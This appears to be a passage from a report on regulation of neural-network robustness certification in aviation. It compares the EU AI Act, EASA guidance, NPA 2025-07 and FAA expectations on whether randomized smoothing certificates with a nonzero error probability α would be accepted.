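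As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act would apply its high-risk requirements to listed uses such as recruitment from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Article 15 applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 of the Act changes the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt at such rules.

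| Text | Legal status | What it asks for | Stated confidence level or α |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's Issue 02 | Guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects | A conservative estimate of failure probability | None in the safety and robustness objectives |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft rules | Likelihood of a hazard per operating hour, according to 120magl | None reported |
| The FAA's characteristics | Expectations discussed with industry | Expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity | A confidence level, but no minimum value |
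| Article 15 of the AI Act | Law, with delayed application | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | None |

Randomized smoothing does not appear in any of these objectives, characteristics or articles. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority should set the acceptable failure probability. This would fill part of the gap, whatever the weaknesses of their method for measuring that probability.

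### How much to infer from silence

These texts mostly describe what an applicant must show and leave the choice of method open. The fact that they do not mention smoothing therefore does not show whether the authorities would accept or reject it.

Regulators' acceptance of statistical evidence elsewhere is a somewhat better guide. An authority that lets a company estimate a network's error rate from a test set has already accepted some chance that the test set was misleading, so it would be inconsistent to reject a smoothing certificate only because its α is above zero. However, the company estimates the error rate once, whereas a system that certifies every camera frame makes 108,000 claims an hour. An authority that accepts 99.9% confidence for one estimate of average performance therefore need not accept an α of 0.001 for each certificate.

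EASA's categories of uncertainty also leave room for disagreement. Issue 02 separates uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge, which more training data can reduce, from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. Sampling error in smoothing fits neither category, because the certifier creates the randomness itself and can reduce the error by running the network more times. The closest instruction is that random effects should be "accounted for in a way that does not compromise safety", and an applicant could argue that a sufficiently small α satisfies it.

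It is also unclear how regulators would treat a classifier that can give different answers for the same image. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will be for networks that do not change after deployment. A smoothed classifier meets that condition in that its weights stay fixed, but it uses new random noise for each prediction. Reusing one stored set of noise would make the answers repeatable, but an attacker who learned the noise could exploit it.

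An applicant can raise these questions before building the product, through an Issue Paper in the United States or the equivalent project document at EASA. The proposal would need to specify α, the number of certificates α covers, and who draws the noise. The authority's answer would apply only to that project, but it would be the first direct evidence of what error probability a regulator will accept.
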